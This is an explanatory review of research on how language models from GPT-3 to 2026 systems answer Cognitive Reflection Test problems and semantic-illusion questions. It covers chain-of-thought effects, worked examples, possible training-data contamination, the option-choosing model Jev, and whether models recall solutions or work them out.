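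Newer tests on harder subjects show that models still have this weakness. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and varied how strongly each question assumed the claim was true. With reasoning switched on, models from 2025 failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. In *Quantum-Audit* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on 350 false-premise questions about quantum computing, at 65.7 percent. One question assumed that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring whole numbers, solves all problems in a much broader class. *Cancer-Myth* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each corrected at most 43 percent of the false assumptions in a set of cancer questions designed to be difficult.

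These scores are not directly comparable with the 2023 series. The earlier questions relied on well-known facts, such as that whales have no gills, while the newer ones often depend on specialist facts that a model may not have. Some of the questions from Sathyanathan and colleagues also require a text supporting the false claim, so agreement may reflect a tendency to please the user as well as a failure to notice the error. The newer scores do show that 88 percent on 50 questions about well-known facts is weak evidence of how a model handles false assumptions in general.

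Hagendorff and colleagues also ask whether models should overlook small mistakes to keep a conversation flowing, as people tend to do, or correct them to limit misinformation. Because this is debatable, an "intuitive" answer to a semantic illusion is less clearly a mistake than answering 10 cents for the price of the ball.

### The June 2023 preprint

Four months before the main study appeared, Hagendorff and Fabi released a preprint with similar conclusions but different numbers. It covers 13 models, including several not made by OpenAI. BLOOM is a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. LLaMA and OPT come from Meta, and the versions tested have about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-Neo is a small open model, and Open Assistant is an open chatbot from a project run by the nonprofit LAION. The table again gives the percentages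 of correct and intuitive answers.

| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Semantic illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0 / 6 | 4 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 40 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2 / 4 | 56 / 18 | 0 / 2 | 8 / 58 |
| OPT 6.7B | 4 / 8 | 48 / 30 | 0 / 6 | 10 / 58 |
| GPT-3 curie | 4 / 6 | 40 / 18 | 0 / 26 | 2 / 84 |
| Open Assistant | 12 / 36 | 40 / 50 | 0 / 30 | 4 / 70 |
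| BLOOM | 0 / 52 | 46 / 54 | 0 / 42 | 10 / 76 |
| LLaMA 7B | 2 / 88 | 18 / 52 | 0 / 38 | 4 / 74 |
| GPT-3 davinci-001 | 0 / 90 | 22 / 64 | 0 / 94 | 6 / 82 |
| GPT-3 davinci-002 | 0 / 98 | 12 / 74 | 4 / 94 | 10 / 86 |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 0 / 100 | 12 / 66 | 4 / 94 | 26 / 72 |
| ChatGPT | 100 / 0 | 78 / 10 | 56 / 6 | 84 / 16 |
| GPT-4 | 100 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 98 / 0 | 92 / 8 |

The intuitive stage also appeared in models from other developers. BLOOM gave the lure on about half of the CRT items and LLaMA on about 60 percent. Size alone does not determine when this stage begins. OPT and LLaMA are almost equally large, yet OPT gave the lure on 8 percent of the Type 1 items and LLaMA on 88 percent. BLOOM, about 25 times as large as LLaMA, gave it on 52 percent. Other differences in how developers trained these models must also have mattered.

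ChatGPT's scores differ most between the two studies. Averaged over the three CRT types, it got 78 percent right in June and 59 percent in October. The whole difference comes from Type 2, where its score fell from 78 to 24 percent. In both studies it got 100 percent on Type 1 and 56 percent on Type 3.

The June items of this type first describe a small group and then ask about a larger one, as Frederick's widget problem does. The October items begin with the question and always ask about the smaller group. Some June items also don't use the same number throughout, such as one in which 3 people take 30 minutes to plant 3 trees, which makes the lure less tempting. The October versions were harder for GPT-4 and all three davinci models. Curie's score barely changed, as expected from a model that repeats numbers.

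The two studies don't isolate which of these changes was responsible, and they may also have used different versions of ChatGPT. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy on the widget problem could be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, depending on the wording.

The changes to the other two types had less effect. In several June items of Type 1, the lure was not a possible price. The October items avoid this by always having a large price difference. For Type 3, the October study dropped items in which something triples and repaired others. In one June item, the drying speed of concrete doubles every day, and the concrete is dry after four days. If it dries 1, 2, 4 and 8 units on successive days, it has dried 7 of 15 units after three days, which is slightly less than half, so the expected answer of three days is slightly off. In the October version, the dried area doubles instead of the drying speed,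 so three days is exactly right.

Scoring differed too. In June, a program searched each reply for the correct or the intuitive answer, and the researchers then checked the results by hand. They reported the knowledge check only for davinci-003, whereas the October study applied it to every model and moved the failures to the atypical category. This probably explains part of the drop in curie's intuitive answers to the illusions, from 84 to 70 percent. The June paper's overall scores, such as 79.5 percent for ChatGPT, combine the CRT with the illusions, while the October paper reports them separately.

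### What the comparison cannot isolate

The scores show when the answers changed much more clearly than why, because both studies tested finished products and OpenAI usually changed several things between one product and the next. OpenAI has also published little about how it trained the later models and has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.

The step from davinci-003 to ChatGPT-3.5 is the most informative, because accuracy rose from 5 to 59 percent and a difference in model size can nearly be ruled out as the cause. Hagendorff and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 is davinci-003 with further training for chat, so the two are probably similar in size. The remaining explanations are the chat training itself, which included conversations where human trainers wrote both sides, and the possibility that the additional training data contained problems like those in the CRT.

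Learning from human rankings does not seem to have been enough either. OpenAI trained davinci-002 on replies that people had rated highly, and davinci-003 was the first of the three that it trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. CRT accuracy rose only from 3 to 5 percent between them. This is suggestive at best, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. Open Assistant's developers trained it for conversation, but it solved only 17 percent of the June CRT items. It was a much weaker model in general, so its low score does not show what chat training would do for davinci.

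The researchers also changed how they asked the questions at this step. They used the "Question" and "Answer" labels mentioned earlier, which invite a short reply, only for the models up to davinci-003. They sent each item to the ChatGPT models as a message to "a helpful assistant", the default setting, which invites an explanation. Each format suited its models, but some of the jump could come from the change in prompt.

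Even less is known about the step to GPT-4, which may have differed from its predecessor in size, data and training method at once. Hagendorff and colleagues consider the overall shift steeper than the general improvement in the models' abilities, but this is an impression, because they did not measure general ability on a common scale. To separate the causes, researchers would need to give the same items in the same format to versions of a single model that differ in one respect at a time.

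## Did written reasoning cause the improvement?

Written reasoning explains part of the improvement, but it was probably not the main cause of the jump from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. The ChatGPT models wrote out steps for most CRT items and the GPT-3 models almost never did, so written reasoning and scores increased together. Hagendorff and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning separately by making davinci-003 write steps and stopping the ChatGPT models from doing so.

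### Making GPT-3 write out its steps

The researchers added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each of the 150 items. Davinci-003, which had not written steps for any item before, then wrote them for every item. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent, and its intuitive answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. Its atypical answers rose from 15 to 43 percent, because it often chose a poor strategy or made mistakes in carrying it out.

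Both factors in the accuracy formula improved. Davinci-003 avoided the lure on 71 percent of the items, up from 20 percent, and got 39 percent of those right, up from 25 percent. If only the first factor had improved, accuracy would have reached about 18 percent (0.71 × 0.25).

The table splits the results by item type, using figures from Hagendorff and colleagues. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and intuitive answers. The last column averages the three types, so it can differ by about a percentage point from the totals in the text.

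| Model and instruction | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-003, no instruction | 0 / 100 | 2 / 56 | 12 / 84 | 5 / 80 |
| Davinci-003, use algebra | 42 / 14 | 26 / 22 | 16 / 52 | 28 / 29 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, no instruction | 100 / 0 | 24 / 44 | 56 / 0 | 60 / 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, shortest answer | 80 / 0 | 28 / 32 | 88 / 2 | 65 / 11 |
| ChatGPT-4, no instruction | 100 / 0 | 86 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 95 / 0 |
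| ChatGPT-4, shortest answer | 84 / 14 | 80 / 16 | 100 / 0 | 88 / 10 |

The instruction helped most on Type 1 items, which can be solved with a simple equation. Accuracy hardly changed on Type 3 items, where davinci-003 still gave the lure about half the time. Since the instruction names a method, part of the gain may come from that hint rather than from writing out the steps.

A more neutral instruction had a weaker effect. In their June 2023 preprint, Hagendorff and Fabi added "Let's think step by step" to their somewhat different items. Correct answers rose from 5 to 18 percent, and intuitive answers fell from 87 to 71 percent. The gain was statistically reliable only on Type 2 items.

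Written steps can lead to the intuitive wrong answer. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026) describes a system in which a small predictor scores partial solutions and selects which to continue. On the original bat-and-ball problem, the predictor may give a high score to a chain that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 and concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, because it reads well. The system may then never try the algebra that gives 5 cents.

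Including the right answer among three options for each item helped davinci-003 even less than asking it for steps. Hagendorff and Fabi tested every order of the options, because GPT-3 tends to favor whatever comes last in a prompt. The model chose correctly 11.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It reached 33.7 percent on Type 1 items, so it almost never chose the correct number on the other two types.

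### Stopping ChatGPT from writing steps

For the opposite test, Hagendorff and colleagues told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining their reasoning. Both models stopped writing out their reasoning. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95 to 88 percent, and its intuitive answers rose from 0 to 10 percent. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy changed by 4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

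ChatGPT-3.5's total score was stable, but its scores on two types of item changed a lot in opposite directions. Without written steps, its score on Type 1 items fell from 100 to 80 percent, but none of the new errors was the lure. The steps had helped it calculate, but it didn't need them to avoid the lure. On Type 3 items, its score rose from 56 to 88 percent without them. Written steps can get in the way by adding chances for mistakes. In one of its longer replies, ChatGPT-3.5 correctly found that a cave was half full of bats on day 59, but it wrote an equation with 2⁶⁰ and took logarithms when it only needed to subtract one from 60.

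Type 2 items give the clearest evidence that writing out steps does not by itself prevent intuitive errors. When ChatGPT-3.5 could answer freely, it gave the lure on 44 percent of these items (38 percent with written reasoning and 6 percent without). When it had to answer at once, it gave the lure on only 32 percent.

ChatGPT-4 sometimes solved items without writing out its reasoning, even when it was free to do so. The study's breakdown by type shows 24 such items, or 16 percent, of which 22 were Type 3. The study's text gives the figure as 24 percent, but that can't be right, since 85 percent of the model's replies contained written reasoning.

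Without written reasoning, davinci-003 got 5 percent right, ChatGPT-3.5 about 65 percent and ChatGPT-4 88 percent. Switching from davinci-003 to ChatGPT-3.5 therefore raised accuracy by about 60 points, while adding written reasoning to davinci-003 raised it by 23. The prompts were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that written reasoning "cannot be the sole explanation" and that the ChatGPT models' immediate answers had become more accurate.

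The results on the semantic illusions support this conclusion. The ChatGPT models were also much better than davinci-003 at spotting the false assumptions in these questions, and their replies included no written reasoning.

### When written steps matter

Written reasoning had only a small effect on ChatGPT's CRT scores, but it could still matter to these models on other tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, compared several ways of asking arithmetic questions. On MultiArith, a set of problems that take several steps, adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. ChatGPT usually wrote out the steps anyway, so the phrase raised its accuracy only from 91.8 to 96.0 percent.

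Chen and colleagues also ended some questions with a phrase that prompts the model to give a number immediately. This lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 75.8 to 44.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that usually take several steps. On AddSub, whose problems need only addition and subtraction, accuracy fell only from 87.3 to 86.3 percent. CRT items need at most two short calculations, so they resemble AddSub more than GSM8K, and a model that already uses the right method gains little from writing it out.

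Written steps seem to matter more when a problem is both misleading and unfamiliar. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), 16 current models averaged 96 percent accuracy on standard probability exercises and 59 percent on counterintuitive ones. Models with written reasoning had a modest advantage on the standard exercises and a much larger one on the counterintuitive ones. This fits the finding that, on 10 percent of CRT items, ChatGPT-4 fell for the lure only when it had to answer at once.

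The benefit does not extend to every kind of bias. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 management scenarios covering six biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Each scenario had a neutral version and one meant to cause the bias, and the size of the bias was the shift between the two answers as a share of the answer scale. Reasoning did not reduce this shift in any of the four model families. In GPT-5.1, where the only change was switching reasoning on, the average shift was 0.30 with reasoning and 0.24 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

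Kraishan also told the models to repeat every number in the question before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, although five are too few to rule out chance (p = .057). As with the algebra instruction, a specific direction seems to have helped more than extra reasoning. But most of these scenarios have no calculation that would expose the error, so they are weak evidence on whether written steps help with a bat-and-ball problem.

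### Worked examples

In another experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues improved davinci-003's answers without asking for written steps. Before each item, they showed it up to 49 other items of the same type with their correct solutions. Examples in a prompt don't alter the model itself, but they become part of the text from which it predicts the answer. For each type, a short rule fits all the examples:

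| Type | Rule that gives the correct answer | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subtract the price difference from the total, then halve the result | 0% | 78% after 30 |
| 2 | Repeat the time stated in the question | 2% | 92% after 2 |
| 3 | Subtract one from the time stated in the question | 12% | 92% after 7 |

When the rule was simpler, davinci-003 needed fewer examples. For Type 2 it only had to copy a number, and two examples were enough. These scores don't show that it understood why the rules work. For example, repeating the stated time gives a wrong answer if the number of widgets per machine changes.

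Davinci-003 may not even have needed a rule to produce the Type 1 result, because some items share the same prices and therefore the same answer. For any of the seven $54 items mentioned earlier, 30 examples drawn at random from the other 49 items will include at least one of the other six $54 items more than 99 percent of the time. The model could then find the answer by matching the prices to those in an example.

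Examples also helped with semantic illusions, where no single calculation applies. Accuracy rose from 18 percent to more than 64 percent with ten or more examples, and to 54 percent with just a warning to check the question for invalid assumptions. But every example answer points out an error, so the examples also teach the model to expect one, as the warning does. A fairer test would include valid questions to see whether the model starts objecting to those too.

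In the June preprint, davinci-003 scored 77.5 percent on the CRT items and illusions combined when given 45 examples per question, close to ChatGPT's 79.5 percent. Seeing similar problems is therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. This result doesn't show whether the same thing happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

### Human feedback, size and training data

Hagendorff and colleagues consider human-feedback training a possible cause, since OpenAI extended it for ChatGPT. The tiny gain from davinci-002 to davinci-003 counts against this, and studies of other tasks suggest that such training does not reliably remove biases. For example, *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that instruction tuning and human-feedback training introduced or strengthened three other cognitive biases.

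*Wait, that's not an option* (2024) tested the same open models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions with no correct option. On arithmetic questions, models trained only to predict text often rejected the options more reliably than their instruction-tuned versions. In the DeepSeek-Math family, a further stage of alignment training recovered some of the loss. The effect of later training thus depends on its content, so "human feedback" is too broad a category to explain the CRT scores.

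Hagendorff and colleagues think model size is unlikely to have caused the improvement because, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 was built from davinci-003. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) later estimated the length of ChatGPT-3.5's embedding, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its scores for the next token. The estimate suggests that ChatGPT-3.5 may even have been smaller than davinci-003.

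Their method relies on a property of the last step in a language model. If the embedding h contains d numbers, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get a score for each of v possible tokens:

ℓ = Wh

Although ℓ contains v numbers, often around 100,000, every possible ℓ lies in a space of at most d dimensions. Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs for many prompts and found the point at which new outputs stopped adding dimensions. They estimated a d of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the largest GPT-3 model of 2020 used 12,288. A model with a smaller d usually has fewer parameters, though the number of layers matters too. The estimate dates from March 2024 and may be for a later version than the one tested on the CRT. If it also holds for the tested version, a smaller model outscored a larger one, and OpenAI's account of how it made ChatGPT-3.5 is incomplete.

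The remaining explanation is the training data, and the researchers changed their minds about it within a few months. In June, Hagendorff and Fabi called it unlikely that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on CRT items and illusions, and thought general training in written reasoning was more probable. By October, Hagendorff and colleagues considered it likely that the ChatGPT models had seen enough CRT-like problems to answer them immediately. One reason for the change was probably the result of the test with the shortest possible answers, which the June preprint did not include. The researchers find this explanation less convincing for semantic illusions, which have much less in common with one another than CRT problems do.

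Other sources make such training plausible. Chen and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4's training data included problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of harder mathematics problems. They suspect something similar for ChatGPT, because it wrote out steps without being asked when doing arithmetic but not when doing some other tasks. When it had to join the last letters of several words, for example, it was right about 3 percent of the time without the step-by-step phrase and 70 percent with it. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) also attributes ChatGPT's and Llama 3.1's habit of writing steps to their later training, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes the data for current instruction-tuned models as rich in step-by-step solutions.

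ChatGPT-3.5's weakness on Type 2 items may still be compatible with this explanation. Davinci-003 learned that type from two examples, so a model that had seen many widget problems should find it easiest. But ChatGPT did much better on the June versions, which follow the order of Frederick's question, than on the October ones. A model that had learned from problems in the familiar wording could show this pattern, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

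Training on many worked solutions to math problems is the explanation that best fits the CRT results. Such training could teach a model to write out steps and also make its immediate answers more accurate, which would explain why both changes appeared at once. This could have happened even if OpenAI's training data did not include the CRT itself. But this explanation is an inference, because OpenAI has not released the data, and the better scores on semantic illusions probably had an additional cause.

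### Evidence from open models before tuning

No published study appears to have given the same CRT items to one open model before and after each stage of its later training. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) did the "before" part in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They tested two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, at many points while the models were still learning to predict text, before any chat training or human feedback.

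Wen and colleagues generated 200 variants of each of Frederick's three problems and asked for just the number. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to the correct answer and to the lure, so written steps could not affect the result. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 model mostly favored the lure on bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems throughout training. After enough training, the 32-billion-parameter version alternated between favoring the lure and the correct answer.

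A model can therefore prefer the correct answers without written reasoning, instruction tuning or human feedback, at least for part of its training. This test is easier than the one davinci-003 took, because the model only has to prefer the correct answer to the lure, not to every other possible reply. The OLMo3 models also learned from much more recent text than GPT-3 did, which probably contains more discussion of these problems. Their developers have released that text, so researchers can check whether it does.

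This switching is a reason to be cautious when comparing any two finished models. On a related test, where the example answers run 1, 2, 3 and can lead the model to continue the series, the larger OLMo3 model scored 81 percent, then 0 percent, then 82 percent at three successive points in training. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that which habit a model follows depends on the text it learned from most recently. If OpenAI's models behaved the same way, some of the difference between davinci-003 and ChatGPT-3.5 could depend on when training stopped.

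## How do the models of 2025 and 2026 answer the test?

Current models get nearly every CRT item right when researchers ask the questions plainly, with or without written reasoning. GPT-4 had already solved 96 percent of the rewritten items in 2023, so later models had little room to improve. Researchers have since published few scores for plainly asked questions, and most of those come from broad studies that include the CRT among many tests.

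### Scores on published items

Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, gave GPT-4 two versions of the CRT and a series of personality tests. One version has seven questions with four options each. For the bat-and-ball question, the options are 5, 10, 9 and 1 pence. The other version has 13 verbal questions that need no arithmetic. In one, Mary's father has five daughters, four of whom are named Nana, Nene, Nini and Nono. The tempting answer for the fifth daughter's name is Nunu, but the correct answer is Mary.

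GPT-4 took each test five times at each of three temperatures. It got all seven multiple-choice questions right in 14 of the 15 runs and six right in the other, and it scored 10 on the verbal test every time. Barua and colleagues conclude that it did better than college students on the verbal test and slightly worse on the multiple-choice test, and they connect the weaker result to the trouble language models have with numbers. But they give the students' multiple-choice average as 7.7, which is impossible on a test with seven questions. By the paper's item counts, GPT-4 got nearly all the multiple-choice questions right and about 77 percent of the verbal ones.

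Perfect scores were common by 2025. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, used a seven-item CRT that includes the lily-pad problem. Six models answered every item correctly:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1
- DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and a reasoning model made by training it further on R1's outputs

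The comparison figure for people, which Zhou and colleagues took from earlier research, is 21 percent.

Their prompts were not completely neutral, since the printed examples include the instruction to "act like a participant in this survey". Assigning the model a personality is a much stronger instruction. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, and even then OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave only one lure in 2,400 answers.

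The same benchmark includes questionnaires about thinking style, which are easy to confuse with the CRT. In one, the model rates how well statements about logical and intuitive thinking describe it. On the rational thinking scale, which runs from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-32B scored 1.00, DeepSeek-R1 0.74 and the further-trained Qwen model 0.69. People averaged 0.60. These self-ratings differed widely among the three models, although all three solved the same seven CRT items. The benchmark's overall cognitive science score averages both kinds of result, so it is not a measure of CRT performance.

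In a separate check for contamination, Zhou and colleagues combined the CRT with two tests of reasoning about probability and reported total scores for several models, including small open ones. The scores are all multiples of 1/17, so the three tests probably have 17 questions in total. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, got 2 of the 17 right, so it solved at most two of the seven CRT items. Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B, also from 2023, each got 3 right. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, got 12 right. The other two tests have only ten questions, so it must have solved at least two CRT items.

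The table lists these results together with those of Jev, the system that answered the 150 rewritten items in multiple-choice form.

| Model | Items | Format | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 published | Four options | 100% in 14 of 15 runs | Barua and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 13 verbal | Free replies | 77% | Barua and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-32B | 7 published | Blank to fill in | 100% each | Zhou and colleagues |
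| o1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs | 7 published | Blank to fill in | 100% each | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 published | Blank to fill in | At least 2 of 7 | Derived from Zhou and colleagues |
| Vicuna-13B, WizardLM-13B | 7 published | Blank to fill in | At most 3 of 7 | Derived from Zhou and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 published | Blank to fill in | At most 2 of 7 | Derived from Zhou and colleagues |
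| Jev | 150 rewritten | Four options | 99% | *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* |
| Jev | 150 control | Four options | 96% | *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* |

### Jev and the control items

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, chooses among listed options instead of writing a reply. It takes a description of a situation and a list of possible answers or actions, and in a single call returns its choice, a probability for each option and a confidence score, but no reasoning text. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, groups it with other "System 1 decision models", which go from an input to a decision in one or a few passes through a network. Developers use them for quick, routine choices, such as whether an email is spam. Roitman estimates that they can respond in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model that writes text typically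 takes half a second to five seconds.

Jev chose the correct answer on 99 percent of the CRT items and the lure, the tempting wrong answer, on 1 percent. This may be surprising for a system of this kind, because in the theory behind the test, System 1 produces the lure.

In one item, a pear and a fridge cost $140 together and the pear costs $100 more than the fridge. The correct price of the fridge is $20 and the lure is $40. For items of this type, the researchers added two more wrong options, half the correct price (here $10) and the price of the other object ($120). They showed every item with its options in four orders and averaged the results, because the order affects Jev's probabilities.

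They also gave Jev a control version of each item, using the same kinds of changes Hagendorff and Fabi tried in 2023. For example, if the pear simply costs $100, the fridge costs $40, so the intuitive answer is correct.

The controls matter because a respondent could do well on the CRT just by distrusting obvious answers. Such a respondent would reject $40 in both versions, scoring 100 percent on the original items and 0 percent on the controls. Davinci-003 had shown the opposite pattern on Type 1 items. A respondent that ignores the difference in wording would choose $20 at the same rate in both versions, and the same is true of $40. Since $20 is correct in the original and $40 is correct in the control, its two accuracy scores can't add up to more than 100 percent. Jev's add up to 195 percent, so it must have responded to the difference in wording.

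Jev's 96 percent on the controls comes from a second run. In the first run it got 88 percent, and the researchers traced the errors to two ambiguities in the questions. In one control, 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, and the question is how long the same group needs for 4 jackets. The researchers expected 4 hours, but if each person sews a jacket alone, 4 jackets still take 7 hours. They added a sentence to all Type 2 items, including the originals, explaining that the workers share every job evenly. They also added a sentence to the Type 3 controls, which leave out the doubling, to specify a constant rate of change. Accuracy rose from 78 to 92 percent on the Type 2 controls and from 85 to 96 percent on the Type 3 controls.

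Revising questions after seeing the errors can inflate a system's score, but these ambiguities were real, and Jev scored 99 percent on the original items in both runs. Most of the remaining control errors also involve odd questions. In one, 8 painters paint 8 paintings in 8 hours, and the model must work out how long they need for one. The intended answer is 1 hour, which requires all 8 to work on the same painting.

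The four options make Jev's task easier than ChatGPT-4's in 2023, which was to produce the answers itself. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* attributes the high score to Jev only having to check each option against the question. This is plausible, but Jev writes no steps that could confirm it. Listing the correct answer is not enough to prevent the error, since davinci-003 still chose the lure on 73 percent of a similar set of items when it had three options.

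### Scores near the maximum

When most models score close to 100 percent, the CRT can no longer separate models that differ on other reasoning tests. Zhou and colleagues also gave the six models with perfect CRT scores an abstract version of the Wason selection task, in which the respondent decides which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B scored 33 percent, and the other four scored 100 percent. On questions about cause and effect, scores ranged from 44 percent for Qwen2.5-32B to 98 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's outputs did better than the original on both tests, but could not improve on the original's perfect CRT score.

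A perfect score on a short test is also weak evidence of perfect ability. If a model solves each item independently with probability p, it gets all seven right with probability p⁷, which is about 48 percent for p = 0.9, 21 percent for p = 0.8 and 5 percent for p = 0.65.

Longer tests are more precise, but even 150 items are too few to rank the best models. Suppose two models would solve 98 and 99.5 percent of all such items. On a set of 150, they would miss 3 and 0.75 items on average, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Flawed items can make as much difference. In the earlier problem about a heap of leaves, a model could reasonably answer one week instead of the expected three. Marking that answer wrong would lower its score by two thirds of a percentage point, almost half the gap between these two models.

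Jev avoided the lures in the CRT but still favored tempting wrong answers on other tasks. The same researchers had it play simple games in which two players choose an action at the same time and a table lists the payoffs for every combination. In one game, option C gave Jev 86, 85 or 62 points, depending on the opponent's choice, and option B gave it 54, 2 or 83. C has the higher average, but the opponent's third option gave the opponent the most points whatever Jev chose. A rational opponent would therefore choose that option, which made B the better choice for Jev. Jev gave C a probability of 79 percent and B 13 percent.

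In games where the option with the highest average payoff was wrong, Jev chose correctly 33 percent of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers told it what the opponent would do, it chose correctly 98 percent of the time. When asked separately to predict the opponent's choice, it was right in 90 percent of these games. So it could usually make the prediction but failed to use it when choosing its own action. CRT items don't require a step like this, because the question contains everything needed to check an answer.

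To find differences between current models, researchers have turned to harder tasks. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) used a more difficult variation of the CRT in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*. A cheaper OpenAI model solved 95 percent of it with aids such as a general strategy and the chance to retry after errors, while a more powerful model solved 75 percent without them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning and found that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) asked eight leading models to invent four new CRT items, review their own attempts and try again, and reported systematic failures.

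High scores on the rewritten items have also become harder to interpret over time. The items have been public since the 2023 study and are available on OSF, a website where researchers share their materials. Any model trained since then may have seen them, unlike the models they were written for. The controls offer some protection against memorized answers, because they keep the objects and most of the numbers but change the answer. If Jev had only memorized that the fridge costs $20, it would have given the wrong answer when the pear simply cost $100.

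## Are the models recalling solutions they have seen?

A model can answer a CRT item in at least three ways. In answer recall, it repeats an answer it remembers, such as "5 cents". In method recall, it applies a remembered procedure because the wording looks familiar, whether or not the procedure fits. In general problem solving, it works out from the question which calculation to do. All three lead to 5 cents for the original bat-and-ball problem, so researchers have to change the problem to tell them apart.

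| Item | Answer recall | Method recall | General problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Rewritten (new objects and numbers, same calculation) | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Altered (similar wording, different calculation) | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Same calculation in unfamiliar wording | Wrong | Unreliable | Correct |

These predictions assume that a model either recalls every answer or works out every answer, but one model may recall some and work out others. General problem solving also uses learned methods, as when a person sets up an equation the way they were taught in school. It differs from recall in that the solver notices when a method doesn't fit.

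In one rewritten item, a pear and a fridge cost $140 together, and the pear costs $100 more than the fridge. Remembering "5 cents", the answer to the original bat-and-ball problem, doesn't help here, so answer recall can't explain why both ChatGPT models solved all 50 Type 1 items in 2023. But the remembered rule "subtract the difference, then halve the remainder" gives the correct price for the fridge, (140 − 100)/2 = $20, and a model can follow that rule without representing why the remainder has to be halved.

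A second study of Jev, the system that chooses among listed options, doesn't rule out method recall either. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) used the three original items, three verbal items from Thomson and Oppenheimer, and an adapted version of each verbal item. Jev chose the correct option in all 500 responses to each question, and no lure received an average probability above 9 percent. Pure answer recall predicts a lower score on the adapted items. But the study used only nine questions, and method recall would also produce a perfect score on the adapted items if they kept the original tricks.

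### A bat that costs more than itself

In 2022, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 a garbled version of the bat-and-ball problem in which the bat costs a dollar more than the bat. No price can satisfy that condition, but GPT-3 still answered 10 cents.

The answer suggests that GPT-3 responded to the question's familiar form and largely ignored its actual wording. But this is weak evidence of recall, because a person might also take the second "bat" for a misprint and answer the question the writer evidently meant. Ten cents is also wrong for that question, so GPT-3 was not recalling a correct solution. It may not have been recalling an answer at all, since Nye and colleagues found that its answers changed with the total price, as they would if it subtracted each time.

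Binz and Schulz also reordered the cards in the Wason selection task, and GPT-3's resulting error is harder to excuse as a charitable reading of the question. GPT-3 had correctly chosen to turn over A and 7 when the cards were listed as A, K, 4 and 7, but it chose A and K when they were listed as 4, 7, A and K. The order doesn't affect the logic, so GPT-3 probably didn't reach its first answer by working out the rule. Binz and Schulz conclude that famous problems can't show whether GPT-3 was reasoning or repeating its training data, and they use program-generated tasks in the rest of their study.

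### New numbers

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether models solve CRT items from memory, a possibility that Hagendorff and colleagues had raised. They modified the same 150 rewritten items in two experiments. One changed the numbers, and the other changed the principle behind the problem while keeping similar wording.

The first experiment used the 50 Type 3 items and five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Google's Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The printed replies date from August 2024. The researchers ended every question with "Please think step by step" and asked each model every question three times, which gave 750 answers for each form of the items.

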